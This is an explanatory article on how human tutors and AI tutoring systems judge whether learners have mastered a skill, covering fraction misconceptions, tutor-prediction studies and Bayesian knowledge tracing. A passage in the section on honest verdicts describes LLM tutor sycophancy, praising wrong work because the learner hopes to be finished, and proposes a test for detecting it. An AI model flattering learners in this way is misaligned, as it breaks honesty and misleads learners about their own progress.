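# Can AI Tutors Honestly Judge Whether a Learner Understands?

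## What does it take to judge that a learner understands?

Tutoring is teaching fitted to one learner at a time. A tutor, whether a person or a computer program, must repeatedly decide whether the learner understands the current point well enough to move on. Each such decision is a verdict, whether the tutor says it aloud or only records it. Verdicts determine what learners work on next and shape what they believe about their own progress, so a tutor can explain everything well and still do harm by passing people too easily. Software has issued verdicts for decades, but chatbots now issue them in ordinary conversation, where the pull towards saying something pleasant is stronger.

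Suppose a learner adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5 by adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. The tutor explains that halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes, rewrites the sum as 3/6 + 2/6, and gets 5/6. The learner says, "I get it now." What can the tutor reasonably conclude?

A tutor who hears "I get it now" has learned hardly anything about whether the learner can add fractions. Adding the tops and the bottoms is a common mistake. Jones, in *What are the common mistakes when adding fractions?*, describes trials by England's National Foundation for Educational Research in which 92% of pupils aged ten and eleven could add fractions with the same bottom number, but only 54% could add thirds to sixths. Many of the rest added tops and bottoms. *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) examines what students say about their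 own understanding, using transcripts of 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored 27 undergraduates in research methods. When a tutor asked "Do you understand?", students said yes 57% of the time and no 7% of the time, and otherwise did not answer. How often a student said yes had practically no relation to exam scores (a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Saying no went with higher scores (0.42), presumably because stronger students were better at noticing what they had missed. The sample is small, and only a tenth of the exam questions covered material from the sessions, so these figures show which students tend to say yes but not whether a particular yes was true.

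A tutor can't observe understanding directly, so it has to infer it from the learner's work. *Knowing What Students Know* (2001), the National Research Council's report on the science of testing, contrasts understanding with height and weight, which can be measured directly. It explains that an assessor sees a person say or do a handful of things and infers a much larger range of things the person could do. *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, 2003) sets out that reasoning as an argument. A generalisation (people who have the skill tend to get such problems right) links the data (a right answer) to a claim (the learner has the skill). The claim then has to hold up against other explanations of the data. In Mislevy's example, a student who solves a logic puzzle might have made a lucky guess, and an answer in under ten seconds would support that explanation.

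A learner who adds two fractions correctly may still add tops and bottoms on other problems. That rule always gives a number between the two fractions, so it can never give their sum, and a correct answer shows only that the learner did not use it that time. *The Sleep of Reason Produces Monsters*, by Siegler, Im and colleagues, reviews an experiment with American sixth and eighth graders. Most of them used different strategies on at least one pair of nearly identical problems, such as 3/5 × 1/5 and 3/5 × 4/5, and often one strategy was right and the other wrong. The children were not much more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones. Apparently, learners can keep an old method for some time after learning a new one, and either may come to mind.

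### Mastery and understanding

Mastery is the ability to perform a defined skill reliably and without help, judged against a stated criterion. For the learner above, the criterion might be getting nine out of ten fraction sums with different denominators right, without hints, on a later day. Understanding is broader, and means grasping why a method works and when it applies. A learner can show it by explaining the method, rejecting an impossible answer, or adapting the method to an unfamiliar kind of problem.

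Siegler and Lortie-Forgues, in *Conceptual Knowledge of Fraction Arithmetic*, propose that someone who understands an operation knows at least whether it will make a number larger or smaller. The learner who wrote 2/5 missed this, since 2/5 is less than 1/2 and adding a positive amount cannot make a number smaller. They also suspect that many people who calculate correctly lack this knowledge. Siegler and Im's review describes a question that asks whether 12/13 + 7/8 is closest to 1, 2, 19 or 21. Students can answer it without calculating by seeing that each fraction is nearly 1, but only 24% of American eighth graders chose 2 in 1978, and 27% did in 2014.

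A tutor can test mastery by setting problems, but judging understanding takes more varied evidence. A tutor who says "you understand this now" usually has evidence of mastery at best. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) shows how large the gap between mastery and understanding can be. Benny was twelve and used a self-paced American programme that required pupils to score at least 80% on a test before moving on. He was ahead of most of his class, and his teacher thought him one of her best pupils in mathematics. In interviews, however, he wrote 2/10 as 1.2 and added 0.3 to 0.4 to get 0.07. He got the second answer by counting the decimal places in both numbers, a rule that works for multiplication but not addition, so some of his tests rewarded it. When he scored below 80%, he looked for the pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit.

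Benny's case shows that a learner can build a long record of passes while using faulty rules that a ten-minute conversation would expose, though one case cannot show how common this is. By Benny's account, the same answer key also rejected a correct answer, marking 2/4 wrong where the expected answer was 1/2, though he knew the two were equal.

### Doing well in the lesson and learning from it

Suppose a learner does a sum correctly a minute after watching the tutor do one. Even if the learner didn't guess, the correct answer may not show learning as psychologists define it. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer, and "performance" for what an observer can measure during or just after practice. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months and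 years, and transfer as applying it in situations unlike those of the training. Recalling next week that 1/2 + 1/3 makes 5/6 would be retention of one fact. Working out 2/3 + 1/4 for the first time would be a modest transfer, and seeing that a recipe calls for the same operation would be a larger one.

Performance during practice can make learning look better or worse than it is. Practising one thing in a block usually improves results during the session, while spacing the practice out usually gives better results later. In a 1969 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people learning to climb a ladder with little rest did worse in training than people with plenty of rest, but had caught up by a later test, once the fatigue had gone. A tutor who judged them by their training would have underestimated how much they had learned. With the fractions learner, the risk is overestimation,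 because repeating a procedure straight after a demonstration, with the worked solution still on the page, is about as favourable a moment as a lesson offers. It is also when tutors most like to ask whether everything is clear. Learners make the same misjudgement about themselves, according to the research that Soderstrom and Bjork review, so they can say "I get it now" sincerely and still be wrong.

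### The two errors and what they cost

A tutor's verdict can be wrong in two ways. In false mastery, the tutor judges that a learner has mastered a skill, but the learner would fail an independent test. A test is independent if the tutor didn't write it, help with it or mark it. In missed mastery, the tutor holds back a learner who would have passed such a test.

A learner wrongly judged to have mastered a skill moves on to work that requires it. In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects in data from Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in seven African countries use over WhatsApp. They estimated each pupil's grasp of one short lesson by knowledge tracing, which turns a series of answers into a probability that the pupil has the skill, and then looked at the pupil's answers in the next lesson on the same topic. Pupils who finished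 the first lesson with the lowest estimates got 53% of the next lesson's questions right, and those with the highest got 83%. When they adjusted for differences between pupils and between problems, the gap fell to about 7 percentage points. Much of the raw gap therefore probably reflects pupils who do well at everything, and the smaller gap is still a correlation.

When a tutor misses a learner's mastery of a skill, the learner wastes time on needless practice. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that such practice can take up as much as 58% of all practice in a badly tuned system. Missed mastery and false mastery can occur in the same course. LearnLab's *Using learning curves to optimize problem assignment* describes a statistical method for finding which skills in a geometry tutor get too much practice and which get too little. But some practice after mastery helps people remember. In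 a classic 1929 experiment, people who kept studying a word list after they could recall all of it, doubling their total number of trials, remembered more of it up to 28 days later. In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues tested this in ALEKS, a widely used commercial system, by randomly assigning some topics to a stricter or a looser pass rule. Students forgot less under the stricter rule, though the advantage shrank with time. It seems reasonable to worry more about false mastery when later work depends on the skill, as algebra depends on fractions.

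Researchers compare gains and losses across different tests using the effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If tutored pupils average 70, untutored pupils average 65 and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 0.5. An effect size of 1, or "one sigma", would put the average tutored pupil ahead of about 84% of the untutored group, provided scores follow a bell curve.

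Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) report in *Easy A's, Less Pay* that having teachers whose average grades were one standard deviation more generous lowered American high school pupils' test scores the following year by about 0.02 standard deviations. That effect is tiny for any one pupil, but the estimated loss in lifetime earnings, added up over everyone a teacher taught in a year, was $213,872. Generosity at the pass mark, however, had no effect on later scores and made pupils less likely to repeat a year. Course grades are very different from a tutor's judgment of one skill, so the study is better evidence that over-crediting can harm learners than of how much harm it would do in tutoring.

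### Honest verdicts, and four ways to a wrong one

The evidence behind a verdict depends on the kind of tutor. An intelligent tutoring system is software with an explicit model of the subject and of the learner. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known family of these systems by modeling how to solve problems in the subject and building the instruction around the model's rules. Such a system typically reaches its verdict when a stored estimate passes a threshold. An LLM tutor is built on a large language model, a system trained to produce text, and converses with the learner about almost anything. Its verdict may be only a sentence ("Great, you've got it!"), with no stored estimate behind it unless the developers have added one.

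An honest verdict reports what the tutor's own evidence supports, including any doubts. This standard compares a statement with the evidence for it, so it applies to programs without any theory of what they intend. An honest verdict can still be false, for example when a learner guesses five answers correctly by luck. A tutor that says a learner has mastered fractions without checking is not being honest, even if it happens to be right. When a learner says "I get it now", an honest tutor can say that the learner followed the explanation and should try a problem alone.

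Wrong verdicts have at least four sources, and the fractions lesson can illustrate each one. The simplest is too little evidence. The tutor sets 1/2 + 1/4, the learner writes 3/4, and they move on. But many children know that sum by heart, and Benny knew it too. Setting more problems would help, and so would admitting that one answer is not enough.

More problems do not always help, because the tutor may misread the answers. Suppose the tutor sets ten fraction additions in which every numerator is 1, and the learner uses a shortcut of adding the denominators to get the new numerator and multiplying them to get the new denominator. The shortcut gives the correct answer to all ten, such as 9/20 for 1/4 + 1/5. But for 2/3 + 1/4 it gives 7/12, and the correct answer is 11/12. The tutor has plenty of evidence but its diagnosis is poor, because it has never set a problem that would separate the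 right method from the wrong one.

A lenient tutor applies a low standard. If the learner correctly converts to 3/6 + 2/6 but then writes 5/12, the tutor detects the error but passes the work as close enough, as it would for anyone who wrote the same thing. Designers sometimes build this in. Hampton, Gish-Lieberman and colleagues note in *Say What?* that conversational tutors may lean against wrongly rejecting good answers, which means accepting more bad ones. There can be good reasons for this, such as to avoid discouraging learners, but the verdict still credits the learner with more than the work shows.

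Suppose two learners hand in the same 5/12. The first makes no comment, and the tutor points out that the denominators should not have been added. The second says that the test is tomorrow and that it would be a relief to be finished with fractions, and the tutor says that the work looks great. This is sycophancy, a tendency to shift what one says towards what the listener wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. In LLM tutors, the suspected cause is training on people's approval. Collecting more of the learner's work does not fix this, because the tutor may already have everything it needs to judge correctly.

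Of the four, only sycophancy depends on what the learner hopes to hear, which suggests a way to detect it by keeping the work the same, changing what the learner hopes for, and checking whether the verdict changes. The comparison works only if the change adds no evidence about understanding. Hearing "I guessed" should make a tutor less sure, whereas a test tomorrow has no bearing on whether 5/12 is right. Learners also don't always hope for praise. One who dreads algebra may be glad to hear that fractions need another week, and a tutor that says so to please them makes a missed-mastery error for the same reason it would otherwise make a false-mastery error. A single transcript can't show whether a tutor accepted 5/12 out of leniency or sycophancy, because the words would be the same.

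## How well do human tutors judge understanding?

Human tutors also misjudge whether learners understand. To measure how often, researchers interrupt a lesson, separate the tutor from the learner, give the learner a task and ask the tutor to predict what the learner will do. The tutor predicts in private and so has no reason to try to please the learner, which means the mistakes mostly come from failing to see what the learner knows.

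Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, used this method in lessons on the human circulatory system. Eleven undergraduates in biology or nursing each taught two eighth graders, the first however they liked and the second using only prompts that asked for more explanation and supplied no content. Twice in each session, the student drew the path that blood takes round the body, and the tutor drew the path as they thought the student understood it. Blood travels in two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body, but a common mistake is to draw a single loop.

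Equipment failures left 15 usable pairs. Tutors identified the student's picture 82% of the time when it was the correct one, but only 15% of the time when the student had another picture. These percentages fit 30 drawings, 17 of them correct, with the tutors right about 14 of those and 2 of the other 13. The tutors would then have been right 16 times in all, one fewer than if they had assumed that every student had the correct picture. In the freely taught lessons, which included only five pairs, the tutors did assume this every time. Across all the lessons, tutors noticed 63% of the facts that students left out, but only 7% of the incorrect ideas that students expressed.

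The same three researchers returned to the question in 2004. They found that tutors judged fairly accurately what learners had understood correctly, but failed to notice their false beliefs and flawed overall understanding, according to *Do Tutors’ Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2010). Such a tutor might see that the fractions learner hasn't grasped common denominators, but miss that the learner is adding the numerators together and the denominators together.

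### Predicting a learner's answers

Herppich and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany with more detailed measures. Twenty-two university biology students each taught a seventh grader they had never met, working through a textbook passage on circulation one sentence at a time. Each session took about three hours, including tests. At the end, the learner answered 25 multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matched a particular misconception. The tutor marked, on the same questions, the answers they expected the learner to give. Both also made drawings, as in the American study.

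Learners correctly understood 49% of the concepts, and tutors assumed they understood 58%. Tutors underestimated misconceptions by a wider margin, assuming that learners misunderstood 26% of the concepts when they actually misunderstood 43%. Learners could also tick "don't know", which they did for 8% of their answers, while tutors expected it for 16%. So tutors mistook some misconceptions for correct understanding and others for gaps that the learner would admit. They predicted the learner's exact answer to 43% of the questions.

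The drawings show a larger error. They were meant to capture the learner's mental model, an overall picture of how the parts of the system work together. Only 36% of learners had a correct mental model, but tutors credited 82% with one. The published statistics fit only one set of counts. Eight learners had a correct model, and their tutors recognised all eight. The other fourteen had an incorrect model, but tutors credited ten of them with a correct one, so all ten errors were false mastery.

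Herppich and colleagues report a p-value of 0.09 for this comparison, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. However, that figure matches a test of whether tutors could tell correct models from incorrect ones, not of whether they were too generous. The evidence that they were too generous is stronger. If errors were equally likely in either direction, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 times. On a scale from 0 to 11, the learners' drawings averaged 7.4 and the tutors' versions of them 10.3, a statistically significant difference.

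### Do better judges teach better?

In the German study, tutors who predicted answers more accurately tended to have learners who finished with better mental models (a correlation of 0.59). Tutors who knew more about circulation also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.47 for the questions and 0.48 for the drawings. Because the study had only 22 pairs, the plausible ranges are wide, from about 0.2 to 0.8 for the link with learning and from just above zero to about 0.75 for the links with knowledge.

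A larger sample would narrow those ranges, but it still wouldn't show that accurate judgement caused the learning, because the researchers measured both at the end of the session. A tutor who expects right answers to all 25 questions will make 18 correct predictions if the learner gets 18 right, but only 8 if the learner gets 8 right, without being any more perceptive in the first case. Since the real tutors also tended to expect right answers, part of the 0.59 probably arose in this way. The link with tutors' knowledge has a similar problem, because knowledgeable tutors may explain better and so produce learners whose answers are easier to predict. Human tutoring raises test scores even though tutors judge understanding poorly, so accurate judgement can't be the only reason it works.

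In *Benefits for Processes Cause Decrements in Outcomes*, Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 39 student tutors either to 45 minutes of training or to reading a short text. The training taught tutors to explain less, ask more questions and respond to learners with hints. It changed how they taught, and their learners revealed an average of 71 gaps and errors per session, compared with 32 for the untrained tutors' learners. But when the tutors then predicted their learners' answers to 16 questions, the trained group got 8.05 right on average and the untrained group 8.21.

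The trained tutors had more than twice as much evidence of what learners didn't know but made no better use of it. Herppich and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar method took up attention the tutors needed to interpret what they heard. They note that tutors who drew out more gaps were less accurate (a correlation of -0.43). Another plausible explanation for this correlation is that weak learners reveal more gaps whoever teaches them, and tutors who expect right answers misjudge weak learners most. Prompting may have helped in the earlier American results, where tutors detected 13% of wrong ideas when they could only prompt and none when they taught freely, but the prompting lessons always came after the tutors had already taught the topic once.

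### What tutors ask and what they hear

Person and colleagues found that tutors learn little from a "yes" to "Do you understand?" Of the other signals they examined in the conversation, the quality of students' answers was the best guide. Students with a larger share of wrong, vague or missing answers tended to score lower on the exam (a correlation of -0.52), and complete answers were associated with higher course grades (0.43).

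Students' own questions were less useful. Students who asked more questions did not get better grades, and if anything got slightly lower ones. Asking how or why something works correlated with higher exam scores (0.44), but only 22% of students' questions were of this kind, so a tutor might not hear one for a long time. Like the figures for "yes" and "no", these correlations measure how well a student was doing in the course, not whether the student had understood the point just explained.

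Still, the tutors used 35% of their questions to ask whether the student was following. Students who later got Bs and Cs in the exams said yes a little over 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the A students and 52% for the weakest students. This pattern was not statistically significant, but if it holds up, students in the middle are the most likely to say yes.

When tutors did test knowledge, they tended to ask easy questions. About 60% of their questions needed only a short answer, which may be why 40% of students' answers were complete and only 14% contained errors. A tutor who asks mostly easy questions hears mostly right answers and may overestimate the student. Tutors also missed chances to ask questions. VanLehn, in *What Do Human Tutors Do?*, considers a student reading a one-page text on cell division. The tutor could ask questions after each paragraph, but tutors typically let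 the student read silently to the end.

### Why tutors overestimate

One explanation is that people use their own knowledge to estimate what others know. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) describes Nickerson's theory of how this happens. A tutor first assumes that the learner knows what the tutor knows, then adjusts for the kind of person the learner is (a twelve-year-old, say), and then keeps adjusting based on what the learner says and does. If the adjustments are too small, the tutor's estimate of what the learner understands stays too close to the tutor's own correct understanding. This fits the pattern of errors in the circulation experiments.

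The theory seems to imply that experts should be the worst judges, and some evidence points that way. Herppich (2013), in *Tutors’ Assessments of a Tutee’s Understanding in One-on-One Tutoring*, cites a study in which experts overestimated novices' performance more than less expert people did, and another in which trainee teachers who knew more mathematics were worse at judging which algebra problems learners would find hard. But in the 22-pair study, tutors who knew more tended to judge better. Perhaps those tutors did not know enough for expertise to harm their judgement. They averaged only 64% on a test about circulation that included advanced questions, and a tutor who is unsure of the subject may not recognise a wrong answer. At that level, learning more could improve judgement, even if long familiarity with a subject later makes it hard to imagine not knowing it.

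Tutors may also follow a plan that leaves little room for diagnosis. In a 1987 study of tutors teaching addition, Putnam called such a plan a curriculum script. As Person and colleagues describe it, the tutor takes the learner through a predetermined set of problems, aiming for a correct answer to each, and rarely diagnoses or repairs a particular learner's misconceptions. A tutor with a script for fractions might respond to 2/5 by demonstrating common denominators again, get 5/6 from the learner on the next attempt, and move on without finding out why the learner first answered 2/5.

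Herppich's thesis indirectly supports this explanation. It compares 21 biology teachers with 25 university students, who all tutored seventh graders on circulation. Halfway through the text, the teachers' ratings of their learners' mental models varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.6 on the 0-to-11 scale. By the end, the standard deviation had fallen to 0.8, and nearly all the ratings were high. The learners still differed as much as before, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The teachers seem to have assumed that everyone had learned the text once they had covered all of it.

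Politeness could make understanding even harder to judge. A tutor may avoid a hard question that would embarrass the student, and a student may avoid saying "I don't understand" because it sounds like a criticism of the tutor's explanation. In *Pragmatics and Pedagogy*, Person, Kreuz and colleagues (1995) place examples of such politeness within a five-step pattern that Graesser and Person had found in tutoring conversations. The tutor asks a question, the student answers, the tutor gives brief feedback, the two improve the answer together, and the tutor checks whether the student has understood. A polite tutor can soften the feedback so much that the student misses the correction, or accept a quick "yes" at the final check. Person and colleagues suggest, based on transcripts of algebra and research-methods tutoring, that politeness is more common in less constrained subjects, where there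 is presumably more room to call a poor answer partly right.

Politeness cannot directly explain the circulation results, because those tutors made their predictions away from the learner. At most, it may have kept them from asking questions that would have exposed a misconception. The experiments also measured only what tutors privately believed, so they can't show whether tutors gave learners an even more favorable judgment. Researchers would have to compare each tutor's private prediction with what the tutor told the learner.

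### Experienced teachers

Most of the tutors described so far were students with little or no training in teaching. The biology teachers in Herppich's thesis had an average of 13 years' experience, and in some respects they judged better. On average, they expected their learners to get 14.2 of the 25 questions right, and the learners got 14.1. The student tutors expected 14.9, and their learners got 12.7. But an average can be accurate even when predictions for individuals are far off, and the teachers' predictions were only loosely related to how well each learner did (a correlation of 0.38, against 0.08 for the student tutors). Some of the student tutors may also have been in the 2010 study, so their overestimates shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

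Experience helped less with mental models. At the end of the session, the teachers rated their learners' models about 2 points too high on the 0-to-11 scale, and the student tutors about 2.3 points too high. The student tutors had been only about 1 point too high at the halfway point, yet both groups felt more confident at the end. Teachers who rated their own judgement as more accurate tended to be more accurate, but the student tutors' confidence had no clear relation to their accuracy. A tutor who knows which judgements are unreliable can check those first, so this ability is worth testing in AI tutors too.

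Research on classroom teachers has more favourable results and draws on far more data. Kaufmann's *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (2024) pooled 122 studies covering almost 86,000 pupils. Teachers' judgements of their pupils' achievement had an average correlation of 0.58 with another measure of it, usually a test, or 0.65 after correcting for unreliable measurement. If judgements and scores both follow bell curves, a teacher with a correlation of 0.58 would put two randomly chosen pupils in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Teachers did about equally well in mathematics and language. An earlier review that Kaufmann summarises found that teachers judged more accurately when they knew which test their judgements would be compared with, and when they had to judge something specific.

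These teachers had usually known their pupils for months, while the tutors in the circulation experiments had known theirs for an afternoon. An AI tutor meeting a learner for the first time is more like those tutors. The teacher studies also measure something different, because a correlation shows whether a teacher can rank pupils but not whether the teacher knows how much each one can do. A teacher who overestimated every pupil's score by 20 marks would still have a perfect correlation of 1, but a mastery verdict depends on how much the pupil can actually do. Herppich reviews research finding that classroom teachers, too, often overestimate their pupils' ability and have particular difficulty judging low-performing pupils.

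## How do tutoring systems measure mastery?

An intelligent tutoring system needs a rule for deciding how many right answers show mastery and for estimating how likely that judgement is to be wrong. Teachers can rarely say either about their own judgements. The best-known rule is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson developed for a Carnegie Mellon tutor that taught students to code. It is named after Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

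Corbett and Anderson's ACT Programming Tutor sets short exercises in languages such as Lisp and checks each step as the student enters it. In *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1992), they divide the first seven sections of the Lisp course into 35 rules, such as how to take the first item from a simple list. The tutor treats each rule as one skill and keeps a separate estimate of the student's mastery of it. Fraction addition could be divided in the same way, into finding a common denominator, rewriting the fractions and adding the numerators. A learner who rewrites fractions correctly but then adds the denominators would get more practice only at the last step.

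### From answers to a probability

Knowledge tracing treats a skill as something a learner either has or lacks. Because this can't be observed directly, the tutor stores the probability that the learner has the skill and updates it after every answer. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes the four probabilities used in this calculation. Initial knowledge is the probability that a learner has the skill before the first problem. The learning rate is the probability that a learner who lacks the skill acquires it at a given opportunity to practice. The slip rate is the probability that a learner who has the skill answers incorrectly, and the guess rate is the probability that a learner who lacks it answers correctly. Developers estimate all four in advance from earlier students' answers.

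Call the tutor's current estimate P. After a right answer, the tutor calculates:

P′ = P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

After a wrong answer, it calculates:

P′ = P × slip ÷ [P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess)]

In both formulas, the part before the division sign is the chance that a learner has the skill and gives this answer, and the part after it is the chance that a learner gives this answer at all, with or without the skill. The practice may also have taught the learner something, so the tutor makes one more adjustment:

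new P = P′ + (1 − P′) × learning rate

A skill might have an initial knowledge of 0.3, a learning rate of 0.1, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. Of 100 new learners, 30 have the skill, and 27 of them get the first problem right. The other 70 lack it, but 14 of them guess correctly. Learners with the skill therefore give 27 of the 41 right answers, so a right answer raises the estimate from 0.3 to 27/41, or 0.66. The learning rate then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34, which brings the estimate to 0.69. A second right answer raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.98. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped to 0.15.

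The tutor stops setting problems on a skill once the estimate reaches a threshold, usually 0.95, so this learner passes after three. Every practice problem also serves as a test question, so there is no separate exam. A higher threshold would let through fewer learners who lack the skill but hold back more who have it.

The mastery threshold applies to the probability that the learner has the skill, not to the share of problems the learner will get right. With a slip rate of 0.1, even a learner who certainly has the skill gets one problem in ten wrong, on average.

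### What lenient marking does to the estimate

Suppose the marker credits 37.5% of wrong answers, perhaps because it accepts answers such as 5/12 as close enough. A learner without the skill now earns credit 50% of the time: 20% by guessing correctly and 30% through leniency (37.5% of the other 80%). A learner with the skill earns credit 93.75% of the time instead of 90%. The learner with the skill used to be 4.5 times as likely to earn credit as the one without it, and is now less than twice as likely.

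| Credited answers in a row | Estimate if the marking is strict | Estimate justified if the marking is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Three credited answers now justify an estimate of only 0.82, but a tutor that still uses the old slip and guess rates will report 0.98. About 18 of every 100 learners who pass this way will lack the skill, although the tutor's figure implies only 2. An estimate of 0.95 would require five credited answers in a row. Rejected answers are as informative as before, because a learner who lacks the skill is still eight times as likely to have an answer rejected as one who has it.

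Developers can correct for a marker's leniency if they know about it. *Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) discusses the Reading Tutor, a program that listens to children read aloud and tends to accept misread words. Its typical settings include a guess rate of about 0.53, so each accepted word raises the estimate only a little. But this correction assumes that the marker is equally lenient with everyone. A sycophantic marker might credit more wrong answers from learners who say they hope to be finished. Re-estimating the four numbers would not fix this, because a single guess rate would be too low for those learners and too high for the rest.

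### How the estimates compared with test scores

Corbett and Anderson checked these verdicts by letting 25 students on the Lisp course practise until the tutor passed them, then testing them without its help. Each student had to reach 0.95 on every rule, which took from 1 to 49 extra exercises. Students who needed more exercises did worse on the test (a correlation of -0.44, after -0.52 in an earlier study), which suggests that 0.95 did not mean the same thing for everyone. The final estimates did not reflect this difference, because they all fell between 0.95 and 1.

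One likely cause is that the tutor used the same four numbers for every student. A slow learner's estimate would then rise at the average learner's rate and reach 0.95 too soon. A later version adjusted the numbers to each student's error rate, and Corbett and colleagues report the results of three tests taken by another 25 students who used it. The model predicted that the students would get 94%, 89% and 86% of the exercises right, but they got 88%, 81% and 81%. Its predictions ranked the students poorly on the easy first test (a correlation of 0.24) but fairly well on the third (0.66). Practising to the threshold helped, since 56% of these students scored at least 90%, compared with 24% of a group that did only the compulsory exercises.

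The tutor overestimated test scores by 5 to 8 percentage points, even though the test exercises closely resembled the practice ones. After two follow-up studies, the researchers concluded that some students had learned rules that worked in the tutor's exercises but not on the test. Low effort did not explain the overestimate, because the students who fell short of their predicted scores spent longer on the test than the others. Forgetting did not explain it either, because the overestimate was no bigger for material that students had practised longer ago. The less a student knew about the basic facts of Lisp, the more the tutor overestimated that student's score (a correlation of -0.63).

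An experiment supports this explanation. Two groups practised until the tutor passed them, which took both groups about 39 exercises on average. One group also got feedback that explained how Lisp's data structures and operators work. On the test that drew on this knowledge, that group averaged 96% and the other 86%. In the group with explanations, 90% of students scored at least 90%, compared with 50% in the other group. The tutor's estimates did not reflect this difference, since it had passed both groups after about the same amount of practice. Benny, the boy who passed his mathematics tests with faulty rules, went undetected for much the same reason.

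### Can the data settle the four numbers?

A tutor's estimates are only as good as its slip, guess and learning rates, and Beck and Chang argue that students' answers are not enough to determine these rates. They compare three sets of numbers, all with a learning rate of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.05. The first has initial knowledge of 0.56 and no guessing, the second has 0.36 and a guess rate of 0.30, and the third has 0.01 and a guess rate of 0.53. All three predict that about 53% of learners will get the first problem right, and their predictions also match on every later problem. But in the first set most learners have the skill at the start, while in the third almost none do. An average learner needs 24 practices to reach the 0.95 threshold under the first set and 32 under the third.

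The formula for the average success rate explains how this can happen. At the nth practice, the rate is:

(1 − slip) − (1 − slip − guess) × (1 − initial knowledge) × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ⁻¹

Initial knowledge and the guess rate affect the result only through the product of two bracketed terms, so a change in one can cancel out a change in the other. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* describes the curve as a function of three parameters, although the model has four.

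Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, reply that the four numbers can be recovered under mild conditions. The averages don't show which learners got which problems right. If nobody can guess, all the learners who get the first problem right must have the skill, and 95% of them should get the second right too. If initial knowledge is 0.01 and the guess rate is 0.53, most of those learners were guessing, and only 58% should get the second right. Individual records can therefore distinguish sets of numbers that produce the same averages.

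Doroudi and Brunskill think the real problem is that the parameter values that best fit the data may contradict their intended meaning. For example, the guess rate may be so high that learners without the skill would do better than learners with it. They show that this can happen when people learn in a way the model does not describe, such as gradually instead of all at once.

Beck and Chang fitted the model to 360 children's use of the Reading Tutor, treating each of 3,532 words as a skill. With an ordinary starting point for the fitting, the model implied that a child would need 5,306 practices to master "Rome" and 22,313 to master "twist". When the researchers built in rough expectations about how fast children learn, these fell to 16 and 15. Predictions of new children's reading hardly changed, however. The chance that the model would rate a randomly chosen success as more likely than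 a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for pure guesswork, went from 0.614 to 0.620. A model can therefore predict answers about as well as another while being very wrong about what learners know, and a developer who checks only the predictions will not notice. *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, 2024) still lists multiple viable sets of numbers among the faults of the usual fitting method.

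### Right answers without the skill

Learners can also get answers right in ways that a guess rate does not capture, most simply by asking for help. Tutors often offer a series of hints, the last of which may give the answer away, and some learners click through to it without trying the problem. Most versions of knowledge tracing guard against this by counting only the first attempt at each step and treating a request for help as a wrong answer, according to *KT Learning Lab 1*, an introductory course.

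This rule cannot stop learners from getting help elsewhere. Corbett and colleagues mention that high school students often helped the person at the next computer, which could be good for learning but made the estimates less trustworthy. The programming tutor also displayed a bar for each skill, with a tick once the student had mastered it, so students could use the missing ticks as clues to which operator to pick. In one Pittsburgh classroom, students competed to fill their bars first, which gave them a reason to look for shortcuts like this.

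Sometimes an exercise lets students answer a question without recalling the method. In an algebra lesson about a cannonball, students calculated its height after 5 seconds and then after 7 seconds. For the second answer, they could repeat the same steps with a different number. When the researchers treated both questions as practice of one skill, they estimated a learning rate of 0.44. When they used only the first question in each problem, where students had to recall the method themselves, the estimate was 0.22. A tutor using the higher rate would raise its estimate of every student's mastery too quickly.

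The same lesson shows what happens when a skill is defined too broadly. Students had to write a formula for the height of an object. They made fewer mistakes with each of the first three problems, whose formulas had two terms, such as −16x² + 640x. Mistakes rose sharply on the fourth, which was the first to need a third term. The designers had treated two skills as one. With the numbers in the worked example above, three right answers are enough to pass, so a learner could have "mastered" the skill without ever seeing a three-term problem. Designers could easily make the same mistake with fraction addition, because far more pupils can add fractions with the same denominator than with different ones. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* lists the reliance on experts to assign problems to skills as one of the model's main weaknesses.

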